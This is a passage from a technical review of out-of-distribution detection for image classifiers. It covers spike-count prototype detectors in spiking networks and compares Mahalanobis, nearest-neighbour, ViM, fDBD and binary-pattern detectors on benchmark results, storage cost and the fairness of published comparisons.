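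A related detector had this problem in *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Terres-Escudero, Del Ser and colleagues, 2024), a paper that shares authors with the original. The remedy was a separate rule that gives a high score to inputs closer to the zero vector than to any class. For KMNIST against Fashion-MNIST, AUROC was 77.5% with the rule and 33.0% without it.

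Weak activity could also explain the failure on grey CIFAR-10. In the convolutional network trained on KMNIST, the energy score detected the photographs well, so their logits were mostly small. In the fully connected network trained on KMNIST, energy had an AUROC of only 45.7% on them, while the prototype detector reached 95.0%. But weak activity can't be the whole explanation, because both scores detected Omniglot well in the convolutional network.

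Some of these failures may be specific to one trained network. When Martinez-Seras and colleagues added a second fully connected layer to the convolutional KMNIST network, its accuracy rose from 87% to 92%, and the prototype detector's AUROC on grey CIFAR-10 rose from 47.4% to 81.6%, though Energy still did better, at 96.8%. Across all the deeper networks, the prototype detector was best in 12 fully connected pairs and 18 convolutional ones, similar to the counts for the original networks. The paper gives one figure per pair, with no spread over repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the extra layer rather than chance.

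### Colour images and event cameras

The colour networks classified 65% of CIFAR-10 images and 75% of house numbers correctly. For each training set, the prototype detector had the highest AUROC on five of the ten OOD datasets.

The paper's two tables of colour results list some of the same figures under different OOD datasets. Both give the count of five out of ten, but their individual results agree for only six of the datasets tested with CIFAR-10. Two of these six come from LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes. The prototype detector reached 87.6% on small patches cut from the photographs and 69.5% on whole photographs shrunk to the same size, while energy reached 74.7% and 74.5%. The subject matter is the same in both sets, so the difference presumably comes from fine texture and overall composition.

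Results were strongest on event-camera data. An event camera reports each pixel's brightness changes as they happen, instead of taking complete pictures. Its output is already a stream of discrete events, which suits a spiking network. The researchers trained one network on event recordings of MNIST digits and another on recordings of hand gestures.

| Trained on | OOD recordings | Prototype AUROC | Best output-based AUROC |
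|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Hand gestures | 99.76% | 83.29% |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 | 99.89% | 92.28% |
| Digits | Lip movements | 99.12% | 92.05% |
| Gestures | Digits | 100% | 100% |
| Gestures | CIFAR-10 | 85.74% | 66.56% |
| Gestures | Lip movements | 99.20% | 95.02% |

Martinez-Seras and colleagues attribute this to spiking networks being well suited to data that change over time. A simpler explanation is that the tests were easy. Digits, gestures, photographs and lips look very different from each other, and the recordings may differ even in basic properties such as the number of events. A recording of unfamiliar handwritten characters would have been a harder test for the digit network.

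### How certain the lead is

The researchers checked the greyscale results with two statistical tests. In one, they ranked the four detectors on each of the 24 pairs, averaged the ranks, and compared the gaps between the averages with a critical distance. For four detectors and 24 pairs, this distance is about 0.96 at the usual 5% significance level. They report that the prototype detector ranked first for both architectures but that its lead was not significant.

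For the fully connected networks, whether ODIN or the prototype detector ranks better depends on how one treats the many ties between ODIN and maximum softmax probability. If tied detectors share the average of their ranks, as is usual, ODIN has an average rank of 2.08 and the prototype detector 2.17, based on the published AUROCs. For the convolutional networks, the prototype detector ranks better, with an average of 1.88 against ODIN's 1.98.

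The other test was a Bayesian comparison with ODIN alone, which counted differences of less than one AUROC point as ties. With the fully connected networks, the prototype detector had 13 wins, 10 losses and 1 tie, and the estimated probability that it is better than ODIN was about 73%. With the convolutional networks, it had 14 wins, 7 losses and 3 ties, and the probability was about 94%.

A 94% probability of being "better" means a 94% probability that the detector wins more often than it loses on pairs of this kind. It doesn't mean that the detector wins on 94% of datasets, and it doesn't account for how large the losses are. The test also treats the pairs as independent, although each set of 24 comes from only four trained networks. If one network has unusually poor logits, as the convolutional Fashion-MNIST network seems to, all six of its pairs can favour the prototype detector, so the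 uncertainty is probably larger than these figures suggest.

On colour images, energy had the best average rank, but its lead was again not significant. In the Bayesian comparison, the prototype detector had about an 82% probability of being better than ODIN. It and energy performed about equally, each with about a 45% probability of being better than the other.

### Combining it with an output-based detector

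The prototype detector and the output-based detectors tend to fail on different inputs, so Martinez-Seras and colleagues tried combining them. The fused detector flags an input only if both detectors do. The table gives the results of fusing the prototype detector with ODIN on the six CIFAR-10 tests for which the paper's tables agree.

| OOD inputs | AUROC: prototype | AUROC: ODIN | AUROC: fused | FPR95: prototype | FPR95: ODIN | FPR95: fused |
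|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 71.65% | 68.10% | 74.85% | 81.56% | 89.99% | 98.13% |
| LSUN, cropped | 87.63% | 74.09% | 86.34% | 49.06% | 90.15% | 95.11% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 69.54% | 72.80% | 76.43% | 84.18% | 86.81% | 97.90% |
| Flowers | 75.77% | 68.71% | 77.36% | 75.59% | 90.54% | 97.76% |
| Assorted objects | 67.02% | 65.88% | 70.40% | 83.81% | 91.53% | 98.61% |
| Road signs | 78.76% | 71.81% | 81.58% | 69.49% | 91.38% | 97.50% |

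Fusion raised AUROC about two to four points above either component's in five of the six tests, but it made FPR95 much worse in all six. At the published setting, the fused detector missed 98% of the food pictures.

The likely reason is that each component kept its own 95% threshold. On the food pictures, the prototype detector caught 18.44% and ODIN caught 10.01%. If the two make their errors independently, both flag an input in

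$$0.1844 \times 0.1001 = 1.85\%$$

of cases, so the fused detector misses 98.15%. The published figure is 98.13%, and the same calculation matches the other five within 0.15 points. The fused detector must then have accepted far more than 95% of ID inputs, perhaps as many as 99.75%, so the published figure is not an FPR95 in the usual sense.

A designer who fuses two detectors this way should loosen both first. If their false alarms are independent, each can flag $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 22.4\%$ of ID inputs, and the fused detector will flag 5%. False alarms are unlikely to be fully independent in practice, so the designer should set the final thresholds by running the fused detector on the calibration set.

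The AUROC gains still suggest that spike counts and logits provide different information. ODIN and energy both use the logits, and fusing them gave an AUROC of 67.8% on the food pictures, no better than ODIN alone. Fusing energy with the prototype detector gave 74.6%.

### Tracing an alarm to parts of the image

An alarm is more useful if an operator can see what caused it. Martinez-Seras and colleagues produce a heat map by projecting both the input's spike counts and the nearest prototype back to the pixels, then subtracting one projection from the other. If $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$ and $L$ is the last hidden layer, the projection of a count vector $h$ is

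$$r(h) = \max\!\big(0,\; W_1^\top W_2^\top \cdots W_L^\top h\big),$$

where the maximum sets negative entries to zero because a spike count can't be negative. The heat at pixel $d$ is $|r_d(h) - r_d(q)|$, where $q$ is the nearest prototype of the predicted class.

Suppose a network has three pixels and two hidden units, with weights (1, 0, 1) for the first unit and (0, 1, −2) for the second. An input has counts of (10, 4) and the prototype has counts of (4, 4). The input projects back to the pixels as (10, 4, 2), and the prototype as (4, 4, −4), which becomes (4, 4, 0) after setting the negative value to zero. Subtracting the prototype's projection from the input's gives a heat map of (6, 0, 2), so the first pixel contributes most to the alarm.

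In a convolutional network, the projection stops at the output of the convolutional layers. The researchers combine the feature maps into one 11-by-11 grid and enlarge it to the size of the image, which makes the heat map blurrier.

They tested the method on MNIST digits with an added mark, either a small white square near a corner or a zigzag line. The table gives AUROC, then the share of marked digits that the detector accepted when its threshold accepted 80% of normal digits.

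| Added mark | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 96.04%, 2.92% | 69.73%, 55.14% |
| Zigzag | 83.73%, 27.05% | 75.06%, 45.11% |

The three output-based detectors did worse in these tests. However, a 5 with a square beside it is still a 5. These alarms were caused by a changed appearance rather than a new class, so they would count as false alarms under the paper's own definition of OOD detection.

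In the published examples, the heat maps usually highlighted at least part of the added mark. They also highlighted the unusually long tip of a normal 5, which was reasonable even though the detector correctly accepted the digit. The maps were harder to interpret when the mark changed the network's prediction. For example, when a zigzag made the network label a 4 as a 9, the map highlighted places where a typical 9 would have strokes.

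The researchers found that the maps became noisier with a second fully connected layer, even where detection improved. They also warn that an input's projection can match a prototype's by chance, which hides the unusual feature. The formula for the map uses only the spike counts, the prototype and the weights, so two different images with the same counts and nearest prototype get identical maps. The map therefore can't show any image detail that the last hidden layer has lost.

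The only evidence for the maps is a few examples, with no measurement of how often the maps locate the mark. Terres-Escudero and colleagues offer an alternative that distinguishes extra features from missing ones. They train a decoder to turn activations back into images, search for an activation vector that fits a chosen class while its decoded image stays close to the input, and subtract that image from the input. Their examples look convincing, but they picked the clearest ones and tuned the method separately for each experiment.

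### Later work on spiking networks

No one seems to have independently replicated the spike-count detector. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (Anumasa, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of the limited work on spiking networks, but its own method compares predictions from several output layers instead of using prototypes. Martinez-Seras has since worked on non-spiking networks too, and ecosyste.ms lists the code for an OOD study of the object detector YOLOv8.

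Terres-Escudero and colleagues compared their detector with the published results of the spike-count detector, without rerunning it. Across 20 greyscale pairs, their detector had an average AUROC of 92.3%, against 84.4% for the spike-count detector and 81.0% for ODIN. On colour images, it averaged 83.8%, against 73.7% for the spike-count detector. With MNIST as ID and Omniglot as OOD, it reached 90.2%, well above the spike-count detector but still below ODIN's 94.7%.

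Terres-Escudero and colleagues replaced the prototypes with many stored activation vectors per class and measured the distance to the nearest ones, but they also changed how the network learns. Their networks used the Forward-Forward algorithm, which trains each layer separately to respond strongly to an image paired with its correct label and weakly to one paired with a wrong label. The greyscale networks had two layers of 1,400 units, and the colour networks used features from an ordinary ResNet-18. Any of these changes could have produced the improvement, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether stored vectors are better than prototypes.

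The closest outside test of distances between spike counts is less encouraging. In *Vmem-φ*, Rana, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) monitored a partly spiking network that finds cars and pedestrians in event-camera recordings, and tried to detect six kinds of simulated sensor fault in single frames. A nearest-neighbour detector using spike counts averaged an AUROC of 52.9%, barely better than guessing. A Mahalanobis detector averaged 60.3%, and their own method, which uses statistics of the units' voltages, averaged 80.9%.

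The spike-count detector found stuck bright pixels easily, with an AUROC of 97.3%. It did worse than guessing on timing errors (40.0%), changes in the overall event rate (34.1%) and blocked parts of the image (45.1%). All three faults can reduce the number of events, so this may be another case of inputs with few events looking typical. The test used neither class prototypes nor new classes, so it isn't a replication. Its results suggest that a distance between spike counts can miss serious sensor faults, and that the voltages contain information about those faults that is lost in the counts.

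## Comparison with Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and other feature-space detectors

A class prototype compresses hundreds of training activations into one vector. Other feature-space detectors keep more of the training data or use different information from it. Mahalanobis distance, for example, adds a covariance matrix. The other main alternatives are nearest neighbours, ViM, fDBD and binary activation patterns.

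### Nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) detector stores the activation vector of every training input and scores a new input by its distance to the closest few. In the version that *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025) describes, the OOD score is the average distance to the $k$ nearest stored vectors $h_{(1)}, \dots, h_{(k)}$:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \|h(x) - h_{(i)}\|_2.$$

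A common variant uses only the distance to the $k$-th neighbour.

A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) detector needs no class labels and assumes nothing about the shape of a class. In the earlier example, class B's training vectors form two crosses, centred on (1,6) and (5,10). The class's single prototype is at (3,8), so an OOD input at that point has a distance of 0. With $k=2$, a k-NN detector gives that input a score of 2.24 and an ordinary input at (1,6.5) a score of 0.5, so it separates them without anyone having to choose a number of clusters.

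Like Euclidean distance to a prototype, k-NN gives every unit the same weight, however much that unit normally varies. It also depends on how densely the training data cover a region, so inputs from a rare class can look out-of-distribution because they have few neighbours. If a class forms one compact cluster, storing all its vectors may not improve on storing only their mean, because the mean averages out the random deviations that individual neighbours retain.

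Wang and Xiao mathematically connect scores that compare an input with many stored vectors per class to scores that use only each class's centroid. They bound the error from replacing the stored vectors with their centroid. If every class uses the same scale, the simplified score ranks inputs exactly as cosine similarity to the centroid does.

### ViM

Virtual-logit matching (ViM), from Wang and colleagues, combines the logits with a measure of how far the features leave the directions in which training features mostly vary. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier set out the calculation. The designer finds the main directions of the training features and splits each new feature vector into a part that lies along them and a remainder, the residual $r(x)$. The length of the residual becomes the logit of an imaginary extra class:

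$$l_0 = \alpha\,\|r(x)\|_2, \qquad s(x) = \frac{e^{l_0}}{e^{l_0} + \sum_{c} e^{l_c}}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ is the average highest logit of the training inputs divided by their average residual length, which puts the imaginary logit on the same scale as the real ones. The score ranks inputs in the same order as $\alpha\|r(x)\|_2 + E(x)$, where $E$ is the energy score.

The toy network from the beginning has a cat unit, a dog unit and a third unit that affects neither logit. Suppose the training features vary mainly in the first two units, the highest logit averages 8 and the residual averages 1. Then $\alpha = 8$.

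| Input | Activations | Distance to cat prototype | ViM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | (8, 1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.8% |
| Unfamiliar object | (8, 1, 9) | 9 | Almost 100% |
| Object between the classes | (4.5, 4.5, 0) | 4.9 | 0.6% |

ViM detects the unfamiliar object easily. But it gives the object between the classes a lower score than the ordinary cat, because that object has no residual and its logits are still fairly large. The prototype distance would flag both objects.

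Like ViM, Mahalanobis distance emphasises directions in which the training features vary little, but its weighting increases gradually as the variance falls. ViM splits the directions sharply into main ones and the rest, so the designer has to choose how many count as main.

### fDBD and NNGuide

The fast decision boundary detector (fDBD) assumes that in-distribution features lie farther from the boundaries between classes than OOD features do. For each class $c$ other than the predicted class $\hat y$, it calculates the distance from the features to the plane on which the two classes have equal logits. It averages these distances and divides by the distance from the features to $\mu_0$, the mean of all the training features. In the formula that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier give, with the sign reversed so that higher is more suspicious,

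$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c \neq \hat y}\frac{l_{\hat y} - l_c}{\|w_{\hat y} - w_c\|_2\;\|h - \mu_0\|_2}.$$

The numerator of fDBD contains only logits, so activity that doesn't affect the logits can change the score only through the denominator, $\|h-\mu_0\|_2$. In the toy network, suppose the overall mean is (4.5, 4.5, 0). The typical cat at (8, 1, 0) scores −1. The unfamiliar object is equally far from the cat–dog boundary but farther from the mean, so it gets a more suspicious score of −0.48.

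However, fDBD can miss an input that is extremely far from a class's prototype in that class's own direction. Multiplying the typical cat's activations by 100 gives a score of −0.62, which makes the input look less suspicious than the unfamiliar object, even though its distance to the cat prototype is about 800.

NNGuide, another detector in the same comparisons, stores a sample of the training features. It multiplies a confidence score computed from the network's outputs, usually the energy score, by the input's average cosine similarity to its nearest stored features. Each similarity is weighted by the network's confidence on the corresponding training input. This lowers the score of inputs that have large logits but don't resemble any training input.

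### Binary activation patterns

A binary-pattern detector records which units were strongly active and ignores how active they were. Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, developed a version for convolutional networks:

1. In each monitored layer, take the highest value in each feature map.
2. Set each value to 1 if it exceeds a chosen percentile of the values in that layer, and to 0 otherwise.
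3. Store the resulting pattern for every training input.
4. Count the positions in which a new input's pattern differs from each stored pattern, and use the smallest count as the OOD score.

For example, with the median as the cut-off, the values (0.2, 3.1, 0.9, 5.0) become (0, 1, 0, 1), and (4.0, 3.0, 0.1, 0.2) become (1, 1, 0, 0). The patterns differ in two positions.

This count, the Hamming distance, equals the L1 distance between binary vectors. A designer could therefore replace each class's stored patterns with a few medians, as in the spike-count detector. For binary patterns, the median at each position is the majority value. Olber and colleagues did not test this, and their detector is closer to k-NN with compressed vectors.

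A detector based on binary patterns was tested on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 in 308 combinations of network, training set, tuning set and test set. The out-of-distribution images used for tuning always came from a different dataset than those used for testing. On VGG-16, the binary patterns had an average AUROC of 91.4%, against 88.4% for a Mahalanobis detector and 86.5% for ODIN. On ResNet-50, the best version of the binary-pattern detector was level with ODIN (85.7% against 85.6%) and one point ahead of Mahalanobis.

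The averages don't show how much the results differed between training sets. For VGG-16 trained on Tiny ImageNet, the binary patterns reached 92.9% and Mahalanobis 84.3%. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, Mahalanobis did better, at 88.7% compared with 83.6% for the binary patterns. Olber and colleagues also note that no layer was best for every network and training set, so the binary-pattern method needs more tuning than a prototype detector on the last hidden layer.

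### Storage and computation

The table shows what each detector must store in addition to the network for an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, 2,048 penultimate features and 1.28 million training images. Sizes assume four bytes per number.

| Detector | What it stores | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| fDBD | Mean of all features | 2,048 | 8 kB |
| Prototypes | One vector per class | 2.0 million | 8 MB |
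| ViM | 1,000 main directions | 2.0 million | 8 MB |
| Mahalanobis | One vector per class and a covariance matrix | 6.2 million | 25 MB |
| Binary patterns | One bit per feature and image | 2.6 billion bits | 330 MB |
| k-NN | Every training feature vector | 2.6 billion | 10.5 GB |

The Mahalanobis detector stores 6.2 million numbers, of which 4.2 million are in the covariance matrix. The k-NN detector stores 1,280 times as many numbers as the prototype detector. Storing ten prototypes per class would take only 20 million numbers.

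Comparing an input with every prototype takes about 2 million multiplications, and Mahalanobis distance takes about 6 million. A k-NN search through all the training features takes 2.6 billion, more than half of what a ResNet-50 needs to process the image, though approximate search can greatly reduce this. fDBD can reuse the logits, so it adds almost no computation.

A detector's running time also depends on which optional steps it includes. On Olber and colleagues' hardware, Mahalanobis took 217 milliseconds per image with VGG-16, compared with 8 for the binary patterns and 3 for the energy score. They used the original settings for Mahalanobis, so the extra time presumably comes from shifting the pixels and scoring several layers.

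Using several layers can also require a lot of memory. Kibinda-Moukengue, Baussard and Beauseroy, in *DNN Layers Features Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, could not run the original Mahalanobis code on a vision transformer because it needed too much memory. Their own detector uses less, even though it stores data for each training image. At each layer, it reduces an image to one number per class, which measures how typical the image's strongest responses are of that class, and then finds the five nearest training images. With ten classes, it stores ten numbers per image at each layer, however wide the layer is.

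On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, this detector had an AUROC of 97.1% against CIFAR-100, compared with 89.1% for Mahalanobis. The evaluation did not include an ordinary k-NN detector, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from using neighbours.

### The 2025 systematic study

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared about 20 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network that they trained from scratch, and on a vision transformer pretrained on a large dataset, which they fine-tuned. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and a version of CIFAR-100 with fewer, broader classes.

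Each score was judged by how many misclassified or OOD inputs the system accepted as its overall acceptance rate rose. The scores were then ranked, and statistical tests identified the group that could not be distinguished from the best.

On the convolutional network, energy, the highest logit and NNGuide did best on near OOD. As the OOD images became less like the training classes, NNGuide, fDBD and class typical matching (CTM) did best. CTM did particularly well with the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. On the vision transformer, GradNorm and kernel PCA reconstruction error were also consistently competitive. GradNorm uses the size of the gradient that would push the prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes. Kernel PCA reconstruction error measures how badly a curved version of ViM's main subspace reproduces the features.

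They attribute this to the convolutional networks being closer to neural collapse. They measured how well the class means line up with the classifier's weight vectors, on a scale where 0 means proportional and 2 means unrelated. For Tiny ImageNet, the value was 0.03 on VGG-13 and 1.13 on the vision transformer. The ratio of within-class to between-class spread was 18 times as large on the vision transformer. Class directions therefore summarised the convolutional features much better.

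For VGG-13 trained on CIFAR-100, the misalignment was 0.13, higher than for the other training sets, and fDBD was in the best-performing group. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier argue that when means and weights diverge, distance to a class boundary separates out-of-distribution inputs better than distance to a class centre.

This is encouraging for prototypes on convolutional networks, although the study's "CTM" uses weights instead of class means. The weights and class means are nearly proportional for Tiny ImageNet on VGG-13, so the result should carry over to prototypes. They differ greatly on the vision transformer, so a poor result with the weights is little evidence of how class means would perform.

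The study also found that projecting the features onto their main directions before scoring, which takes little computation, helped both the class-mean version of CTM and NNGuide detect moderately different OOD images with the convolutional network. This projection removes the residual that ViM uses as evidence, so directions that are useful to ViM can add noise to other detectors' scores.

### Class means, covariance and neighbours on the same network

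*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether discarding the covariance and the individual training vectors makes prototype detectors much worse. It compares 21 detectors on eight ImageNet classifiers. Its OOD set is 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that turned out to belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One image, labelled as an electric ray, shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish.

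These images are very near OOD, since people had originally accepted them as members of the training classes. They also came from the same collection process as the ID images, so a detector can't succeed by relying on differences in photographic style.

The table gives FPR95, where lower is better. "Class mean" is a prototype detector with one prototype per class, which scores an input by its cosine distance to the nearest class mean.

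| Network | Energy | Class mean | k-NN | Mahalanobis++ | ViM | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 88.9 | 86.1 | 91.5 | 82.3 | 87.0 | 89.3 |
| SwinV2-B | 73.4 | 80.8 | 85.5 | 76.5 | 82.7 | 82.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 70.8 | 76.8 | 81.4 | 70.7 | 77.7 | 78.9 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 69.9 | 71.1 | 78.6 | 68.2 | 77.6 | 79.5 |
| ViT-B | 74.5 | 78.5 | 83.5 | 69.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| EVA02-L | 67.2 | 67.9 | 75.3 | 65.0 | 68.2 | 71.6 |
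| DINOv2, frozen | 71.1 | 70.7 | 76.0 | 70.1 | 68.7 | 73.6 |
| DINOv3, frozen | 70.8 | 67.5 | 84.0 | 74.8 | 79.8 | 82.1 |
| Average | 73.3 | 74.9 | 82.0 | 72.1 | 77.0 | 79.6 |

Class means did better than k-NN on all eight networks, by about seven points on average, even though k-NN stores over a thousand times as many vectors. Mahalanobis++, which adds a covariance matrix to unit-length features, did better than class means on seven of the eight. Its average lead was about three points, but on ViT-B it was 9.5.

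Energy also had a slightly lower average FPR95 than class means, without storing any features. But class means ranked inputs better overall, with an average AUROC of 77.0% against 73.3%, so neither score is clearly better.

Because the sample is small, each FPR95 has a 95% margin of error of up to 3.9 points, as Rozumnyi and colleagues calculate. The difference between two detectors tested on the same images usually has a smaller margin, about 2.4 points if they disagree on 10% of the images. The lead of class means over k-NN is therefore convincing, but several of the gaps between class means and Mahalanobis++ could be due to chance.

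All these detectors perform poorly in absolute terms. Even the best combination, the relative version of Mahalanobis++ on DINOv3, accepted 64.4% of the OOD images. On NINCO, the set of cleaned OOD photographs, however, Mahalanobis++ with EVA02-L accepted only 16.9%.

The Mahalanobis family also outperformed k-NN on broader collections of OOD images. Janiak and colleagues averaged FPR95 over five OOD datasets, including NINCO. On ViT-L, a large vision transformer, their version of Mahalanobis distance averaged 25.3%, against 34.3% for k-NN and 25.0% for ViM. On BEiTv2, another transformer, the averages were 37.2% for their Mahalanobis distance, 42.6% for k-NN and 39.3% for ViM.

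### What changes the ranking

In the systematic study, only the vision transformer was pretrained, so its contrast with convolutional networks could come from pretraining instead of architecture. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B, and a transformer, ViT-B, that were both pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The FPR95 of fDBD was almost the same on both, at 78.9% and 78.8%, and that of class means differed by less than two points. This suggests that architecture matters less than the systematic study implies, at least for very near OOD.

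Janiak and colleagues compared models of the same family with and without this pretraining. The table gives average FPR95 over five OOD datasets from the OpenOOD benchmark. The Mahalanobis version in the table uses ID data to set how strongly feature lengths are scaled.

| Model | k-NN | ViM | Mahalanobis, chosen scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet only | 50.0 | 53.0 | 45.5 |
| ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 47.7 | 36.1 | 35.8 |
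| DeiT3, ImageNet only | 47.5 | 47.2 | 43.2 |
| DeiT3, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 37.0 | 37.5 | 35.5 |

On ViT, pretraining moved ViM from the worst of the three detectors to nearly the best, while k-NN barely improved. On DeiT3, a transformer trained with a different recipe, all three improved and their order hardly changed. The choice of detector therefore depends on more than whether the model was pretrained.

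Frozen models may behave differently again. The DINO networks learned their features without labels, and Rozumnyi and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top. On DINOv3, Mahalanobis++ had an FPR95 of 74.8%, seven points worse than class means, but subtracting the distance to the overall Gaussian lowered it to 64.4%. This fits the earlier finding that relative Mahalanobis distance helps most when a model has not been fine-tuned. On DINOv2, the three scores were within about a point of each other.

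The effect of the number of classes is harder to isolate because datasets with different numbers of classes usually also contain different images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier come closest to isolating it by comparing two versions of CIFAR-100, one with the original 100 classes and one with fewer, broader classes. On the convolutional network, energy, the highest logit and NNGuide did best with the broader classes, while fDBD was among the best with the original 100. More classes may favour geometric scores, but each broader class also contains more varied images, which makes a single direction per class less suitable.

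Even on one network, the best detector can depend on the kind of OOD input. With EVA02-L, Mahalanobis++ had the lowest FPR95 on six of the 14 older OOD sets that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested. ViM was best on two, including pictures of plants, of which it accepted 1.2% as in-distribution. Five other detectors were best on the remaining six.

### Which comparisons are fair

A fair comparison runs every detector on the same trained network, each with its best standard preprocessing. Many published comparisons run the Mahalanobis detector without scaling features to unit length. In Kim and Yoon's results for a ResNet-50, ViM had an average AUROC of 84.3% and plain Mahalanobis 66.5%, but scaling raised Mahalanobis to 87.1%. On Swin-B, a transformer, plain Mahalanobis matched ViM at 87.1%. The systematic study also used unscaled features for Mahalanobis distance, so it doesn't show whether prototypes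 beat the scaled version.

Tuning also often makes comparisons unfair. Olber and colleagues used separate OOD sets for tuning and testing, which is much better than tuning on the test set but still assumes that the designer has some relevant OOD images. In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) tuned on random noise to avoid favouring any test set. ODIN worked best in their tests on ImageNet and a collection of images of 434 kinds of place.

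Picking the best of many detectors after seeing the test results has a similar effect. Suppose 21 detectors all have a true FPR95 of 70%, and each is measured on 655 test images with independent random error. The best would appear to have an FPR95 of about 67%. In practice the errors are partly shared, so the bias is smaller, but figures such as the 16.9% on NINCO, the best of 21, are still slightly optimistic for someone who has to choose a detector in advance.

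Some OOD sets also contain ID images, and a detector that correctly accepts these is marked wrong. When Rozumnyi and colleagues switched from 11 popular datasets to cleaned samples of them, the best detector's average FPR95 fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. On a dataset of species images, it fell from 40.2% to 15.1%.

A model pretrained on 21,000 classes may already have been trained on the objects used as unfamiliar inputs in a test. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge that they did not fully check for this overlap. Their results remain valid for that model, but they may overstate how well it would detect objects that were not in its training data.

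No single benchmark covers all the detectors described here. Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods on ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point out that these did not include NNGuide, fDBD or CTM. Rozumnyi and colleagues give the fairest comparison of class means, covariance and neighbours, but it covers only ImageNet classifiers, and its results for individual detectors are all on very near OOD data.

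### Choosing a detector

Plain prototypes suit a network trained from scratch whose classes form compact clusters, especially if most OOD inputs will look clearly different from the training classes. They are also the safer choice when there are too few training inputs to estimate a covariance matrix, or when the detector has to run on a small device. Designers should always compare them with the energy score, which adds almost no computation and sometimes works better.

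On a server, the covariance matrix adds little overhead, so there is seldom a reason to leave it out if training data are plentiful. Mahalanobis++ is the natural default for a large pretrained and fine-tuned classifier, particularly when near-OOD detection matters. For a frozen model, relative Mahalanobis distance is also worth testing. If the matrix's extra 17 MB is too much for a small device, storing only the variances adds just 2,048 numbers.

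Storing neighbours is harder to justify at ImageNet scale. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' test, it used the most memory and did worse than class means on every network. It makes more sense when class labels are unreliable or missing, classes have irregular shapes in feature space, or the training set is small. Storing 512 features for each of 50,000 CIFAR images takes only about 100 MB. For larger datasets, several prototypes per class are worth trying first, and keeping all the neighbours is justified only if it detects noticeably more OOD inputs at the same false-alarm rate.

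ViM is worth testing when OOD inputs are likely to activate directions that the training classes hardly use, and fDBD is worth testing when memory is very limited. Both use the logits, so either could complement a prototype detector if the designer calibrates the combined score as a whole.

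## How the method fails and how to notice it

A prototype detector can miss unfamiliar inputs or flag familiar ones for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. The failures described here are unintentional, but inputs can also be crafted to evade the detector, as Fort found in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022).

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

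The detector cannot distinguish an OOD input from an in-distribution one if both produce the same activation vector in the layer it reads. This can happen because training a classifier favours only the features that distinguish its own classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* demonstrates this with a ResNet-18 trained on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. The network classified 95% of test images correctly, but its activations for dog images overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

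The paper's general argument is that feature-based detectors measure whether an input's activations are unusual, while the user wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution. The best possible score for that purpose is the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x \mid \text{ID})$, and ID data contain no information about the numerator.

In a one-feature example from the paper, the feature is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 for ID inputs and 2 for OOD inputs. Distance to a prototype at 0, the true ID mean, gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A prototype at −100 gives 92.1%, even though it describes the ID data very poorly. But if the OOD mean were −2, the prototype at −100 would give 7.9%, while the one at 0 would still give 85.5%. The class mean is therefore a sensible compromise when the designer doesn't know where OOD inputs will land, though it is rarely the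 best prototype for any particular kind of OOD input.

The researchers also divided the errors of Mahalanobis distance on four ImageNet networks into two main parts. The first part, which they treated as irreducible, was the error of an "oracle", a linear classifier they trained to separate ID features from OOD features. The second part came from irrelevant directions. When they kept only the number of principal directions that worked best for each OOD dataset, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one dataset made detection worse on others, so a designer can't choose them in advance.

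The oracle's errors are not always irreducible. If OOD inputs surround a class evenly, no linear classifier can separate them from it, but distance to the class mean can. The oracle can also overestimate how well OOD inputs can be detected. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) points out that a direction that only identifies one OOD dataset will work perfectly on both halves of that dataset.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, argues that some apparent failures are mistakes in the test. One benchmark of scanned documents used memos as the unfamiliar class, although the network had been trained on memos. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 55.5% and k-NN 63.4%. After Balachandran retrained the network without memos, the figures rose to 93.7% and 92.4%.

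This reply covers only some cases. Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD datasets for signs of the same mistake and flagged only one, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as OOD, which is hard for other reasons. The dogs in the three-class experiment were also truly new to the network. Even on corrected benchmarks, Balachandran found that a probe trained on labelled ID and OOD examples separated the two much better than any detector fitted to ID data alone. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the probe reached 88%, while the detectors reached 51% to 60%.

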